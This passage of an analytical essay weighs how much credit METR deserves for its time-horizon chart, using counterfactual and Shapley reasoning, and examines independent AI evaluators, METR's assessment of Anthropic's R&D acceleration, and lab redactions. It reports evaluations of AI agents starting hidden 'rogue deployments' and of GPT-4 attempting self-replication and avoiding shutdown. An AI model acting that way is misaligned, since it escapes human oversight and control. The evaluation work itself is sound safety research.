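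A steep line would not necessarily have misled people more than METR's did. Compared with METR's later doubling time of 131 days, the 84-day line was too fast by a factor of about 1.6, and METR's original 207 days was too slow by about the same factor. The commenter also found that without GPT-2 and GPT-3, o3 was more or less on trend and the doubling time was about 130 days, almost exactly the figure METR published the following January. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have been the hardest models for anyone else to add, made METR's forecast too slow. But they also showed that the growth wasn't just a brief burst, which a line through one year of releases can't show.

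Haste could have made a substitute worse in other ways. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models scientists who can take longer to improve their work but risk a rival publishing first. It predicts that teams will rush the most promising projects the most, because those attract the most rivals. METR spent a year or more on its tasks and timings with no obvious competitor. If several groups had been racing, one of them would have published sooner, but probably with fewer timed attempts, so a shorter delay would probably have meant a somewhat worse substitute.

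### Dividing the credit

All the estimates so far are of counterfactual credit, which can give people too little credit when more than one person could have done the work. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that Leibniz would have invented calculus without Newton, and Newton without Leibniz, so each gets zero counterfactual credit for it.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s, avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. If either of two organizations would have been enough, whichever arrives first adds everything and the other adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

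The same calculation works for a delay. Suppose a measure in hours would have caught on after 24 months without METR or AISI. Suppose also that AISI alone would have produced one after 12 months, and that METR produces one immediately. Then METR alone saves 24 months, AISI alone saves 12, and the two together save 24.

| Order of arrival | METR adds | AISI adds |
|---|---|---|
| METR, then AISI | 24 months | 0 months |
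| AISI, then METR | 12 months | 12 months |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18 months | 6 months |
| Counterfactual credit | 12 months | 0 months |

The Shapley values add up to the 24 months the world gained, while the counterfactual credits add up to 12 and leave half of the gain uncredited.

The counterfactual credit for a result can also add up to more than the result is worth. METR could not have drawn its chart without models to test, and the companies that built those models could not have had an independent chart without an evaluator. If both were indispensable, each can claim all the credit. Sempere gives an example in which this leads to a worse outcome. Two donors can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project would fail if either withdrew, so each donor can claim all 15 units and prefers it to a separate project. The world then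 gets 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value would give each donor credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so both would choose the separate ones.

The Shapley value has at least four weaknesses when applied to METR, although the essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls it the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases.

The table gives AISI six months of credit for a chart it did not make. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, whereas AISI is credited for having been able to make the chart. That may be a fair way to value a capable backup, which is a form of insurance, but it is an odd way to credit someone for a result.

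The answer also depends on how one groups the contributors. In Sempere's example, a small charity that sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. If Epoch AI could also have produced a measure within 12 months, METR's share would fall from 18 months to 16, with 4 each for AISI and Epoch. Each further rival of the same kind would bring METR's share closer to its counterfactual credit of 12 months. The two rules therefore nearly agree if METR had many slower rivals, and differ most if it had only one.

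The calculation also needs many more guesses than counterfactual credit, which requires an estimate only for a world without METR. With METR, Epoch AI, AISI, OpenAI and Ngo as contributors, someone would have to estimate how soon each of the 32 possible combinations would have produced a measure, and the evidence is barely good enough to estimate one.

The most serious objection to Shapley shares is that they can mislead people deciding what to do next. Suppose a donor can fund either a programme that saves three lives, which another donor will almost certainly fund anyway, or one that saves a single life and has no other backer. Dividing credit equally between the two donors gives 1.5 lives for the first programme, so a donor who maximizes that share picks it and achieves almost nothing. Counterfactual credit correctly favours the second programme, by one life to nearly zero. Someone deciding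 in 2024 whether to fund METR's timing work needed to know how soon it would otherwise have happened, which a Shapley share does not measure.

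## What the case shows about independent evaluators

METR saved forecasters roughly a year with one chart. Whether other outside bodies could do the same depends on whether the chart succeeded because METR was independent of the labs or because of circumstances peculiar to METR and to task length. METR's later work offers some evidence, since much of it concerns other questions and relies on what labs choose to reveal.

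### What labs have little reason to publish

Labs often compare their models with rivals' models, but they pick the benchmarks and can test only what their rivals release. In early 2026 METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, as METR explained in posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

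Labs also have little reason to look for results that make their products seem worse. In a randomized trial by METR (2025), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks on their own projects when they could use AI tools, though they thought the tools had made them faster. The result applies only to early-2025 tools in one setting, but a company selling such tools would have gained nothing by publishing it.

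The trial also changed how METR read a lab's own evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risks from automating its research were low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

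Third, a lab has little reason to keep using one method for years. It can drop a benchmark when its models do well on it, or rewrite a threshold when its view of the risks changes, as Anthropic did with the one it set at 2–8 expert hours. Cotra (2026) writes in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims" about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Outside organizations struggle with continuity too, as METR's series stopped in May 2026 and resumed six months later with different tasks.

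Labs publish some bad news, especially when it also shows how capable their products are. Anthropic released internal data showing that AI was speeding up its own development, even though such data strengthen the case for regulation. AI research acceleration is therefore a hard test of what an outside evaluator adds, because the lab had already disclosed a good deal about it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

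Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is little more than half a year of one person's work, far less than METR spent timing programmers. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and forecasts, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

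METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the answer depended heavily on the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in an earlier system card | about 1.7 times |
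| METR's main analysis, with more unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices METR tried | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The first figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only public models could have explained the data by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Evidence from unreleased models, available only to evaluators with access, made a lasting speed-up more likely and raised the central estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

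METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of it.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant gain in research speed from AI but put it below twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two passages side by side and reports that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic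 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's 2024 safety policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

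METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended S-1 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing suggests that METR had some influence. But Anthropic was about to go public and had its own reasons to be careful about what it disclosed, so METR may only have brought the announcement forward.

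Anthropic already knew nearly everything METR found, and had itself produced the central estimate of just below two. METR contributed by informing people outside the company. It had done the same earlier with its time-horizon chart, which, according to one METR researcher, mostly showed the public what labs already believed.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a summary of the redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important ones in a table. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis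 of what might slow further progress was among the missing parts.

Outsiders could refit the data behind METR's time-horizon chart and check its doubling time, but no outsider can do the same with the Anthropic assessment. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A House of Commons committee has also been unable to obtain the full report so far, after asking Anthropic for it in late November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, while broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions and accepting that the redactions make the work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish a document but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

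### Access on the company's terms

METR needed little permission to make its chart. It wrote the tasks, paid people to do them, and tested mostly models that anyone could buy access to. A lab could have slowed the work by withdrawing old models, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, but could not have edited the result. In the Anthropic assessment, by contrast, Anthropic owned the evidence and could decline individual requests.

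Companies can also refuse access altogether. In September 2026, while METR was working on Anthropic's data, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute (Ruberry 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The institute is a government body with far more money than METR, a nonprofit, but it got less access from Anthropic that month.

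*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR could not be one because it is not meaningfully independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

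In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in it and not depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it acknowledges that labs give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

The charge about independence has looked weaker since November. METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May, Anthropic gave it wider access in October, and METR then publicly contradicted the company's August report. Anthropic had not cut off METR's access over the criticism. But this is evidence from one company in an unusual year. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for embedded outside evaluators and named METR as a suitable one, so shutting METR out would have been embarrassing.

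The criticism that METR lacks authority still applies. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Unlike a bank with its supervisors, Anthropic can also send them away.

### Two other outside tests that labs adopted

In an earlier case, METR's forerunner, ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI included the results in the system card it published with the model in March 2023. The testers connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. Given a little money and a cloud account, the system was ineffective at earning more money, setting up copies of itself and protecting itself from being shut down. The testers had not fine-tuned the model for these tasks and did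 not have the final version.

The result was reassuring and OpenAI published it in its own document, so the evaluators did not expose anything the lab would have hidden. Their lasting contribution was the question of whether a model could replicate autonomously. Anthropic wrote autonomous replication into its safety policy within six months, and OpenAI did the same by the end of 2023.

Few others were ready to do this work in early 2023. The UK institute did not yet exist, and it later borrowed METR's tasks. Google DeepMind published its own tests of whether models could spread themselves in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. DeepMind's researchers already had ARC Evals' example, and might have taken longer without it.

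Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published it in January 2025, after offering $500,000 in prizes and collecting questions from nearly a thousand experts. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI reported a score of 26.6% on it in the deep research announcement that also charted success against human hours. Other labs soon reported their scores too.

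Many other tests could have taken the exam's place. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI had commissioned. David Rein's science questions were already standard in model launches. If the exam had never appeared, labs would probably have reported some other difficult test within weeks, though perhaps one covering fewer subjects. The exam's makers had kept mainly questions that existing models got wrong, the practice Beth Barnes of METR criticizes because scores then rise quickly. Scores on the exam did rise quickly, and leading models now answer most of its questions correctly.

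| Outside test | Nearest alternative | First clear uptake by a lab | Rough delay for labs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication tests, March 2023 | Google DeepMind's tests, March 2024 | Anthropic's policy, after six months | A year or more |
| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | FrontierMath and other hard question sets | OpenAI's launch of deep research, in under two weeks | 0–3 months |
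| METR's time horizons, March 2025 | OpenAI's own time ratings | OpenAI's public account of progress, after eight months | About 5 months |

The delays are judgements, like the earlier ones for METR. The test that labs adopted fastest was also the easiest to replace, probably for the same reason. Labs already reported exam scores, so they could easily adopt a new exam, and several groups were writing exams because labs would use them. In 2023, nobody was in the habit of testing whether a model could copy itself. Speed of adoption is therefore a poor measure of counterfactual credit, though three cases can't establish much of a pattern.

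### Why a famous success says little about the average

The table lists these three tests because labs adopted them. Outside groups also produce tests that no lab uses, and people seldom mention them when discussing what evaluators achieve. The UK institute sorted agent tasks by expert hours ten months before METR published its chart, but that work had no comparable effect.

One success is weak evidence of how valuable a field's projects are on average. Suppose each evaluation project saves the world either 12 months or nothing. In a strong field one project in five succeeds, so the average project saves 2.4 months. In a weak field one in twenty succeeds, so the average is 0.6 months. If each field runs 20 projects, the chance of at least one success is 99% in the strong field and 64% in the weak one. Learning that a field had at least one success therefore favours the strong field by only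 about 1.5 to 1, although its average project is worth four times as much. A funder would learn far more from the number of failures.

Selection also distorts estimates of cost. The chart cost something like $1.5 million to make, which is little for a year of better forecasts, but nobody could have funded it separately from METR's other work. In October 2024 METR announced about $17 million for a whole programme of work through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organized by TED. If nothing else in that programme had mattered, the chart's real cost would have been the full $17 million, about eleven times higher. Other parts evidently did matter, including the developer trial and the reviews of Anthropic, so the real cost is somewhere between the two figures.

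Early press coverage would not have shown which of METR's projects mattered most either. METR's home page lists ten press items from 10 to 21 July 2025, just after it published the developer trial, and only two from March 2025, when the chart came out. A donor judging by headlines that summer might have concluded that the trial was METR's most important work.

### What this means for a funder

Since nobody can pick the successful project in advance, a funder has to decide how many evaluators to support and of what kind. Judging each evaluator by its own counterfactual effect can be badly misleading when they could replace one another.

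Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 50% chance of being able to publish an important finding. The probability that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If one evaluator closes, the probability falls to 75%, so each evaluator's separate effect is 12.5 percentage points. Closing all three lowers the probability by 87.5 points, although their separate effects add up to only 37.5. A funder who dropped every grantee with an effect below 15 points would therefore drop all three while expecting to lose very little.

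The Shapley value avoids this by dividing the whole 87.5 points among the three evaluators. It would still be a poor guide to whether to add a fourth, because a fourth like the others would raise the probability by only about six points.

The result in this example depends mostly on the evaluators being independent of one another. If all three need permission from the same company, and the company gives it half the time, the finding appears at most half the time however many evaluators there are. Evaluators that share an office, a donor and a circle of friends can also fail together. A funder therefore gets more from a second evaluator that would survive whatever stopped the first. That could be a government body with a legal right of access, or a group like METR's original time-horizon team that collects its own evidence.

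Another risk of having many similar evaluators is that a company can give more access to whichever is least troublesome, and the threat of losing access may make the others less critical. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. The risk would be smaller if every evaluator insisted, as METR did, on the right to disclose redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on them, since a company could not escape that condition by switching. Donors are well placed to require this condition, because evaluators that take no money from labs depend on donors.

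Evaluators can also complement one another. METR could not have produced its figure of 1.9 without Epoch AI's index. Epoch received no special access and may never have expected its index to be used in an assessment of a lab's internal progress. A funder who paid only for embedded teams like METR's would not have funded the public tool that this estimate relied on.
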